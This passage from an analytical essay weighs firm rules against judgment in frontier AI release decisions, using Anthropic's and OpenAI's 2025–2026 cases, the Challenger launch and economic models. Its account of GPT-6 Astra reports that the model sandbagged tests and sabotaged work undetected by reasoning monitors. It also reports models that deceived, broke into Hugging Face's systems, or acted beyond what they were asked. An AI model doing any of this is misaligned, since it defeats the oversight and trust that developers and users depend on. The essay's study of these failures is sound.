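A hard rule doesn't remove the decision maker's interest. If a policy requires a pause once a model reaches some level of capability, the company no longer decides whether to pause, but it still decides whether the model has reached that level. The company's interest in releasing the model can bias that finding just as it could have biased the release decision.

This created the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable calls. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave the same incentive as one of its reasons for the change.

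The pressure to shade an estimate is strongest when it is close to a threshold. If precautions increase gradually with the estimated risk, shading the estimate by 2% changes very little, but if a pause depends on crossing a threshold, the same 2% can decide whether the company pauses. The dispute over whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2 shows how small the difference can be.

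The delegation model sharpens the objection. A detailed contingent rule might assign a permitted release to every possible finding. If the developer makes the finding itself and nobody can check it, the developer can pick the release it wants and report the finding that permits it. However carefully the rule was written, it then blocks only the releases that no finding would permit. It restricts the developer further only to the extent that the finding is hard to fake, either because the test is mechanical or because someone without the same interest can check the result.

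A company that exercises judgment still has to estimate the risk, and it has the same commercial reason to prefer a low estimate as a company bound by a rule. The fact that rules distort findings therefore does not show that judgment is better. However, a company exercising judgment can admit to a high risk and still go ahead, so it has less to lose by being honest, but its findings also have less effect on what it does.

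GovAI's analysts favour honesty in this trade-off, with reservations. They compare three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and rely on an exception that took competitors' behaviour into account, or drop it and explain why. They think relying on the exception would have created its own perverse incentive, for the company to argue that its models added little to the overall risk. Dropping the commitment seemed preferable to them, but they also expect a published report admitting to an unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause.

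Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its progress towards them, and decides what to redact, with independent review only under narrow conditions. GovAI criticises this as "grading its own homework". Vague criteria add to the problem because outsiders can't easily show that a company misapplied them. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021) find a similar trade-off in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*. A standard that lets firms use judgment to classify their projects gives investors more relevant information, but it is harder to enforce than a uniform benchmark.

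### Broken promises

A company's own rule binds it only if breaking the rule would hurt the company. Most of that harm comes from how people react, which is why Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its rules led people to argue about trust as well as the merits of the changes.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees that Anthropic should have announced the change openly if it wasn't going to keep its commitments. He objects that people had relied on those commitments and that Anthropic had benefited. In an online exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports the new version, concedes that the early text and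 many employees' statements made the commitments sound more ironclad than made sense. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should now describe itself as "intending" to do things, because it can no longer credibly use the word "committed".

Karnofsky's defence is that the policy was always meant to change, and its text allowed for revisions from the start. He says the aim was for a company to feel embarrassed if it fell short, which doesn't require an unbreakable promise. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that change is bad. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes, but not hard to change all policies for any reason.

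Judging each revision on its merits when it comes up is reasonable as far as it goes, but Kydland and Prescott identify a problem with choosing the best action at each moment. In their example, people build houses on a flood plain because they expect a government that decides this way to protect the houses once they are built. Similarly, a revision can be right on its merits and still lead staff, rivals and governments to expect that the next commitment will also give way when it becomes hard to keep. A comparison of the old text with the new one leaves out this effect. Mowshowitz makes much the same point by saying that public anger was the mechanism that enforced the policy.

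How much Anthropic lost depends on how many people believed it would pause. GovAI's analysts were less worried than others because they already doubted that it would. If they were right, Anthropic gave up little real restraint, though its future promises may be less believable. The analysts think trust in the company will depend on whether it follows its new policy.

A company under pressure can usually find a good explanation for revising a rule, so its rules will barely constrain it if the public forgives every revision that comes with one. But if the public forgives none, companies will either stick to mistaken rules or stop writing rules that could ever work against their interests. A sensible reaction would probably depend on timing, because a company that weakens a rule long before it applies has less to gain than one that weakens it with a finished model waiting for release.

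### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers had advised against launching. The decision to launch is one of the best-documented cases of people with an interest in the outcome using their judgment shortly before an irreversible act.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Cold rubber is stiff and seals more slowly. A freezing night was forecast in Florida, and in a telephone conference with NASA officials, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

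Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, attacked the recommendation. They pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a much warmer flight, at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature and that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent one. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company's managers then decided among themselves to recommend launching.

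The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, concluded in its 1986 report that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Engineers testified that they normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. The evidence was inconclusive, and the default had changed to launching.

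The evidence the participants needed already existed, but they focused on the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The Commission looked at all 24 previous flights and found damage on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. Waiting until the last evening gave the participants the latest forecast but left them only a few hours to analyse years of data.

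The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a detailed study of NASA's records, that, contrary to the usual moral of the story, the managers did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers had first seen O-ring damage in 1981. Each time it recurred, they analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made somewhat more damage seem normal, a process Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance". By January 1986 the managers were mostly following NASA's procedures, and the argument about cold was weak by the standards of evidence that everyone shared, including the engineers.

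If Vaughan is right, bias can affect a decision without anyone weighing money against safety at the time. Pressure to keep flying had already influenced what people counted as an acceptable risk and a good argument. An AI developer could have the same problem even if its staff are sincere. A run of releases without a catastrophe can make a level of risk feel normal, even if those releases prove little about safety.

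A firm rule against launching with the joints below 53°F would have stopped the launch that morning. It would not have stopped any of the 24 earlier flights, since none had been colder. The managers would have had to justify an exception, so the engineers would not have had to win an argument against their most important customer. A request for an exception might also have reached the senior NASA officials who gave final approval. The Commission found that these officials didn't know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continued opposition.

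The rule would not have repaired the joint. Gas had damaged O-rings in warm weather too, so the same design could have failed on another day. Someone would also have had to choose the right limit. NASA already required an air temperature of at least 31°F for launches, and this launch complied at 36°F. Much of the engineers' concern about cold came from a flight in January 1985, so a rule written before then would probably have failed to account for the danger, as the existing one did.

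A rule would not have helped either if the people under pressure could set it aside. In the summer of 1985, after hot gas had seriously damaged the seals in another joint, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy had the authority to waive it, and did so for every flight that followed, including Challenger's.

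## What catastrophic and irreversible harm changes

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint and the shuttle flew again in 1988. The AI accidents that people worry about most might not leave anyone the chance to fix the mistake. People disagree about whether decisions that risk such accidents need firm rules or careful judgment. Kaplow's cost model favors neither, because higher stakes make it worth spending more on both. But catastrophe also has effects that the model leaves out, and some of these favor rules while others favor judgment.

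### Large losses and weak tests

In the earlier release example, the test cleared 72 safe models and two dangerous ones out of every 100. If a dangerous release loses *L*, releasing only the cleared models is worth, on average:

0.72 − 0.02*L*

This was 0.32 per model with a loss of 20, and it falls to zero at a loss of 36. Above 36, the developer should hold back even the models that pass the test, so no test result can change the decision. The developer then loses nothing by adopting a flat prohibition that doesn't use the test.

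The test is worth most at moderate stakes. At a loss of 9, a developer without a test does equally well by releasing everything or releasing nothing, and the test adds 0.54 per model. At higher losses, the two dangerous models that the test misses offset more of the benefit.

A better test makes the evidence worth following again. If the test flags 99% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and still clears 80% of safe ones, following it is worth 0.72 − 0.001*L*, which is 0.62 at a loss of 100. The table compares this test with the original and with the earlier, very cautious one, which flags 95% of dangerous models but clears only half of the safe ones. Holding everything back is always worth zero.

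| Loss from a dangerous release | Release everything | Follow the original test | Follow the very cautious test | Follow the 99% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 36 | −2.70 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 100 | −9.10 | −1.28 | −0.05 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | −99.10 | −19.28 | −4.55 | −0.28 |

High stakes therefore make better tests more valuable, but they are not by themselves a reason to prefer judgment to rules, because a contingent rule could use the 99% test just as well.

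Judgment can still help by catching dangerous models that the test misses, and this benefit grows with the size of the loss. But the harm from wrongly overruling the test grows by nearly the same proportion. With a loss of 20, catching one missed model made up for releasing about one in seven of the flagged models at random, and with a loss of 30 the fraction is still about one in seven.

It is hard to show that a test is good enough. To be 95% confident that a test misses at most 1% of dangerous models, a developer would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to flag every one. Developers can train some dangerous models on purpose, but those may be easier to catch than a model that became dangerous by accident. Better testing also takes time and money, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get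 days with a model before release instead of weeks.

Anyone who argues for a prohibition because the stakes are high also needs an estimate of how likely the danger is. If 1% of new models were dangerous instead of 10%, the original test would justify releasing cleared models up to a loss of 396.

### Why courts may come too late

A court that applies a standard after the harm can influence a company only if the company expects to be sued and to have to pay. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four conditions that determine whether society should rely on liability or on regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

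Knowledge is the condition that most favours liability, because liability lets the company decide how careful to be, and a developer usually knows its own model better than any agency does. But the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that people observe only the capabilities they test for, so a developer may not know what its model can do either. Governments may also know more than developers about some threats, such as the plans of hostile states.

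Ability to pay points strongly the other way. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets this out mathematically. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, and *h* the harm if one happens. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company with assets *y* and a chance *q* of being sued after an accident instead minimises

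*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose that a precaution costs $1.5 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. (These figures are invented.) It is worth $10 billion to society. A company with $200 billion in assets would save only $2 billion in expected damages, which is still enough to justify the precaution. If victims would sue successfully only half the time, it would save $1 billion and skip it.

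Under the formula, liability also stops increasing with the size of the harm once the harm exceeds the company's assets. Liability would give this company the same incentive to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe as a $200 billion one. Shavell notes that even large firms can do more harm than they can pay for.

The chance of a successful lawsuit is probably low for some AI catastrophes. If a terrorist used several chatbots and a library to make a weapon, victims would struggle to prove which source had been essential. Harm spread thinly over millions of people is also hard to litigate. The judge Richard Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, cites the 2008 financial crisis as damage that lawsuits could not have prevented, because courts couldn't have measured the losses, traced them to their causes or combined the claims. After the worst catastrophes, there might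 be no functioning courts.

Liability normally costs less to run than regulation because, as Shavell (2012) shows, courts examine a company's care only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check everyone. But frontier releases are few enough that reviewing every one in advance is affordable, even though their rarity makes rules expensive per use. Examining a dozen models a year from each developer would cost very little compared with the possible harm.

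On balance, Shavell's conditions favour control before release. Posner reaches the same conclusion about catastrophic injuries in general, and adds that graver injuries are harder to deter because the injurer is less likely to be able to pay for them.

But neither argument shows that the control has to be a rule. Posner observes that prevention and rules tend to go together but are not the same thing. The law against selling illegal drugs is a clear rule that the authorities enforce by punishing people afterwards. For medicines, regulators emphasize testing each new drug for safety and efficacy before anyone may sell it, and they often judge those tests by a standard, as the Comptroller of the Currency does with new banks. A regulator could do the same with AI models, which resemble new drugs because there are few of them and each may reach millions of people.

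Liability can still help with smaller harms that a developer could pay for. In Shavell's model, combining liability with regulation is usually best, and the regulator can then require somewhat less because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier companies to do more than the minimum. But if companies can pay for too little of the harm, as is probably the case for AI catastrophes, this effect disappears and the regulator has to set the requirement as if liability didn't exist.

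Developers might even prefer clear requirements in advance. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes and that the resulting uncertainty discourages useful activity. Safety requirements set beforehand can reduce that uncertainty if companies that comply face lower penalties or none.

### The value of waiting

Someone who makes an irreversible decision cannot use what they learn afterwards to change it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for the development of natural areas. If people preserve a valley this year, they can still dam it next year, but once they flood it they cannot get the old valley back. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which comes from the information people can gain and still use by delaying an irreversible commitment.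 Economists call this *quasi-option value*.

Suppose a model has passed the original test but still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, with a loss of 20 if it is. Releasing it at once is worth 0.43 on average. Now suppose a three-month study would establish for certain whether the model is dangerous, and waiting for it would reduce the gain from a safe release by a tenth. Waiting is then worth 0.88 on average, about twice as much, even though immediate release is also worthwhile.

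Now suppose the developer could withdraw the model when the study came in, and a dangerous model would do damage of only 1 in the meantime. Releasing it at once would be worth 0.95, so the developer would do better to learn while people were using the model. The OECD stresses that the argument for waiting also requires some opportunity to learn. If the developer learned nothing from the study, waiting would be worth 0.34, less than releasing immediately.

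Some AI releases are much easier to reverse than others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, though it can't undo what people have already done with it. Once it publishes the weights, it can't get them back. The case for delay is therefore much stronger for publishing weights than for giving customers access, and it is stronger when somebody is running the study that the developer would be waiting for. Some of the waiting periods proposed in 2026 rely on this reasoning.

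The same argument can apply to writing a rule. Fagan and Khan describe a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that they can't recover the cost of making it, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of having the rule is growing, and its immediate benefits are small. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, find that waiting is more valuable for a precise law than for a vague one, presumably because new information is more likely to make a precise law's details wrong.

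Frontier AI fits these conditions only partly. Time spent on a threshold that turns out to be useless is lost, and a good rule will probably become more valuable as models become more capable. It is less clear that the environment is becoming more certain, since models are getting harder to measure. The immediate benefits of a rule are small only if the next few models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers who wait until they are sure this is no longer true may act too late.

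For catastrophic risks, the cost of writing a rule is a poor reason to wait. In an earlier example, a rule took 60 more staff-weeks to write than a standard, which comes to $600,000 at $10,000 a week. A rule that lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in a million would be worth $1 million. This also weakens the argument from rarity, which is mostly about saving effort. The main reason to delay a detailed rule for these risks is that it might be a bad one.

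So irreversibility can favour delaying both a release and the rule about releases. These delays conflict only if developers may release whatever they like until the rule is ready. A company or government can avoid the conflict by adopting a simple restriction first and working out the details later. A restriction that proves too strict can usually be repealed. Repeal may be slow and some of the losses permanent, but a bad restriction is still much easier to undo than a catastrophe.

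### When the most optimistic developer decides

So far only one developer has been deciding. If several can release similar models, the one that is most optimistic about safety determines whether the public is exposed to the risk. Suppose that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release, and that each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

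1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or 41%. With ten developers it would be 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The curse arises even if everyone wants what is best for the world and nobody's estimates are biased. One of their examples is the Australian grazier Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits in 1859 because a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to do it to start a plague of rabbits.

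Commercial bias makes the problem worse. If it raised each developer's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise from 41% to 67%.

Developers who can't consult each other can compensate by being more cautious. In one of the model's cases, a lone decision maker should act on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. The true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1 here, so this is a big adjustment. But developers in a race have an obvious reason not to make this adjustment.

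Deciding together helps more, at least if the errors are independent. If the five developers followed a majority vote, at least three of them would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to 0.9%. Giving the decision to one of them at random would reduce it to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate leaving the decision to one person with a norm under which only the tallest person may decide.

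Errors at frontier developers are probably not independent, because the companies use similar tests and some of the same outside evaluators. The paper that presents the model acknowledges that information in real cases often isn't independent. If all five developers relied on a single test, the extreme case, the chance that anyone releases the AI model would be 10% instead of 41%. But when that test is wrong, all five release at once, and voting can't prevent this because they all vote the same way. Correlation thus weakens both the curse and its main remedy, which is one reason to want evaluators who use different methods. Kolt similarly favours a portfolio of diverse regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail together.

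The model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. One company's AI system may be safer than another's, or have better safeguards. The assumption is most reasonable when a single source is enough to cause the harm, as with instructions for making a weapon.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to make the decision jointly, and a shared rule is only one way to do that. A single regulator using judgment would also remove the curse. Separate company rules would not, because the loosest one would determine what reached the public. National laws have the same weakness if several countries have frontier developers. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about international problems in general.

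A simple shared rule has the practical advantage that people can agree on it quickly. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists agreed to stop first and left the details until they knew more. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI developers could do something similar, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the paper leaves open what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

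A version of the unilateralist's curse also affects agreements that need every party to join, because one mistaken refusal can block them. If a pause works only when all five developers join, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 41% chance of failing.

There is also a respectable case for unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes it in reply to Bostrom and colleagues, who themselves concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some unilateral action was a useful corrective. Neither suggestion shows that conformity is better on average. But even if unilateral action has a good average record, that is little reassurance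 when a single failure could be irreversible.

### What a rule can miss

The best argument against relying on rules for catastrophic risks is that a rule covers only the dangers its authors thought of. Suppose a rule lists nine of the ten equally common ways in which models turn out to be dangerous, and perfect tests exist for those nine. Out of every 100 models, developers following the rule release 90 safe ones and one dangerous one. The average value per model is 0.90 − 0.01*L*, where *L* is the loss from releasing a dangerous model. That is 0.70 at a loss of 20, but −0.10 at a loss of 100, so following even this rule would then be worse than releasing nothing.

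If someone with the power to stop a release noticed the unlisted danger half the time, the result at a loss of 100 would be 0.40. Gaps in a rule matter more when losses are large, for the same reason that missed detections do.

A list of AI dangers seems likely to have such gaps. Kolt describes a model that went from complete failure on some logic and maths questions to nearly perfect accuracy just by being trained for longer. An AI system trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. Someone listing dangers before these experiments might well have left out such abilities.

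A rule can also apply at the wrong stage. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing and without human direction. Even a complete ban on releasing those models would not have prevented this, because the harm came before release. A rule requiring testers to isolate the models might have, but only if someone had anticipated the problem and the isolation had worked.

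Gaps in a list of tests do the most damage when passing the tests is enough for a developer to go ahead. A rule can instead require a model to pass before release, but leave someone free to stop a model that passes. In the delegation model, a cap works in much the same way, because it allows any release narrower than the limit. Under either arrangement, people can act on dangers nobody foresaw, but can't talk themselves into ignoring the listed ones. But the freedom to be stricter does little good if the only person who has it wants to release the model.

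This is also a reason for caution about Schwartzstein and Shleifer's suggestion to protect compliant companies from lawsuits in some situations. A developer that has passed every listed test and can no longer be sued has less reason to look for dangers those tests don't cover.

### What a needless prohibition costs

A prohibition appears to give up no benefits in the release example only because the example assumes a large loss and a poor test. If the true loss is 10 instead of 50, banning releases gives up 0.52 per model compared with following the original test. The lost benefits could include medical research and better defences against hackers, and some may save lives.

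Some of the costs of holding back may also be permanent. The OECD notes that policy costs, like environmental damage, can be irreversible, for example when a business has invested in equipment that has only one use. A developer that stops for a year may lose staff and customers who never come back, as well as its influence over how others build AI. Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad doesn't remove the need to compare holding back with going ahead, because both are infinitely bad if each carries some chance of catastrophe.

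The most serious drawback of holding a model back is losing ground to less careful rivals. Suppose the loss is 100 and a careful developer has a model that the original test has cleared. Releasing it is worth −1.7 on average, so the developer would normally hold it back. But suppose holding it back might lead a rival to release an untested model it would otherwise have withheld, and that release is worth −9.1 on average. Releasing the tested model then has the smaller expected loss if the chance of this is more than about 19%.

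This argument can be sound, but only if the careful developer's release prevents the rival's. If the rival would release anyway, a second dangerous model only adds to the risk. The careful developer's release could also provoke the rival into moving faster. Nearly every developer can believe it is the careful one, and each has a commercial reason to, so a company's own estimate of that 19% deserves some suspicion. A rule that also binds the rivals removes most of this drawback, but no company can write one alone, and a national law may not apply to the rival that matters.

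## How recent frontier AI decisions were made

Since May 2025, developers have restricted, delayed or cancelled several models. They have also released some after short testing, or after loosening a requirement that was about to apply. Written criteria explain only part of the restraint. The decisions can be compared by whether the criterion existed beforehand, what evidence the company had, who decided, what the company stood to lose by holding back, and what happened next. In every case the developer made the decision itself, sometimes after consulting outsiders.

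### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the written threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Most of the evidence concerned biology. In one trial, described in Anthropic's system card, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold improvement. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated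 an improvement of up to 2.8-fold as an acceptable risk and one of 5-fold or more as a significant additional risk.

Taken literally, this puts Opus 4 on the acceptable side, but each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true scores were at opposite ends of those margins, the improvement could have been as small as 1.3-fold or as large as 6.3-fold, so the trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable risk from a serious one.

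The other tests didn't settle the matter either:

| Test of Opus 4 | Level of concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8-fold, significant extra risk from 5-fold | 2.53-fold |
| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules the danger out, over 80% points to it | 83% and 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matching experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory questions of four kinds | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
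| Virology questions with images | Average expert score | Above it, as was the previous model |

A rule requiring ASL-3 for any model that crossed at least one of these lines would have covered Opus 4. It would also have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released with ordinary safeguards, because that model already beat the experts on the image questions. A rule requiring ASL-3 only for models that crossed every line would not have covered Opus 4.

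Anthropic said at the time that its policy required stricter protections for a model that had reached the threshold, and also for one that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. The default under uncertainty was therefore to apply the stricter protections. But Anthropic also described the decision as extra caution that its policy allowed, so it is hard to say whether a rule or a judgment produced it.

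After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to use the new protections on its next top model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready early and start improving them. It therefore made much of its decision about Opus 4 before it had the evidence on that model. The test results mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4. Sonnet 4 produced only a 1.70-fold improvement in the planning trial, and Anthropic kept it under ordinary safeguards. That decision also took some judgment, because Sonnet 4's virology scores of 55% and 64% were in the range that called for further evaluation.

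At Anthropic, one team wrote a report on the model's capabilities and another criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the final decision.

The precautions imposed a fairly small burden. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place and expected its filters to need a moderate amount of extra computing power and to block some legitimate requests, but it still released Opus 4. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests cleared the model, but whether the model needed them remained unclear for more than nine months.

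### Holding back without a clear rule

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, although its scaling policy did not require this. The company relied almost entirely on its judgment at the time. The evidence of danger, the model's hacking ability, was also much clearer than it had been for Opus 4.

The restriction delayed Anthropic's general sales by roughly two months. In June it released a safer version, and its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

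The year before, OpenAI had delayed a model for a different reason: in July 2025, shortly before it was due to publish an open model's weights, it postponed the release indefinitely to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that nobody can take weights back after publication (OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025)). This is the argument for waiting before an irreversible step, and OpenAI had tests to run in the meantime. It released the model, gpt-oss, later that year.

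### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

GPT-6 Astra is probably the clearest case of a written rule slowing a frontier developer down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't deploy a model at the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

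In August 2026, internal evaluations over a few days showed a big advance in Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development and, as Axios reported, paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. As with Opus 4, the company acted without proof of the danger because it couldn't rule it out.

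The slowdown had drawbacks beyond the delay. New monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). Pausing may also have had commercial benefits. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

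The rule was much less specific about how the slowdown should end. OpenAI had to meet a standard, to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and its own leaders judged whether it had. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with limits on access to the most powerful hacking tools.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 27 days was enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes substantial work, including tighter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

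But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI checks the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. They are still worrying, because a developer that can't rely on its monitors has worse evidence for its next decision too, and a more cautious company might have waited.

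OpenAI also announced during the slowdown that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. It didn't use the rewrite to avoid the framework's top threshold, though the timing invited suspicion because a model was approaching that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing Critical level to Astra.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, lists honesty among the areas in which the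 model failed. The bar seems to have been internal, unlike the published Critical level, and outsiders can't tell how much of it OpenAI had set before the results came in.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company with a finished model won't always find a reason to release it. It is weaker evidence that companies can resist commercial pressure when they have more to lose. OpenAI gave up a probable improvement in how well its models work without help, but it still had three new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The test results also seem to have been fairly clear, and a developer's bias does the most harm when results are ambiguous. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI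 #195*).

### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

In November Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had revised the written criterion in May "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz agreed with the finding in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

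Gradual improvement can also be hard to catch, as Anthropic's earlier assessment of Opus 4 showed. Anthropic had to rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the higher threshold. One test asked unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms, and nobody knew what score would be worrying, so Anthropic compared Opus 4 with the previous model. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and the older model 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic warned that this reasoning can have a "frog-boiling effect". If each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer can cross an important threshold even though every comparison looked reassuring.

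The other evidence in 2025 also had limits. An outside expert spent two days questioning versions of the model about designing weapons. On some of the computational biology tasks, models could score well by finding published answers. Anthropic counted this evidence as weak or partial and relied on all the evidence taken together. Its tests may have improved since, but a finding that a model is below a threshold still depends on how hard the testers looked for dangerous capabilities. Such a finding also means the company doesn't have to take further precautions.

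At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said the company would use the time to work on security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The new model didn't exist yet, so the decision couldn't have been based on tests of it.

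Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is only 5% to 7% of the delay, presumably because smaller experiments continue and other companies don't stop. The estimate covers only when the capabilities arrive. The delay could be worth far more than two or three days if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious weakness in its security, but otherwise it may achieve nothing more.

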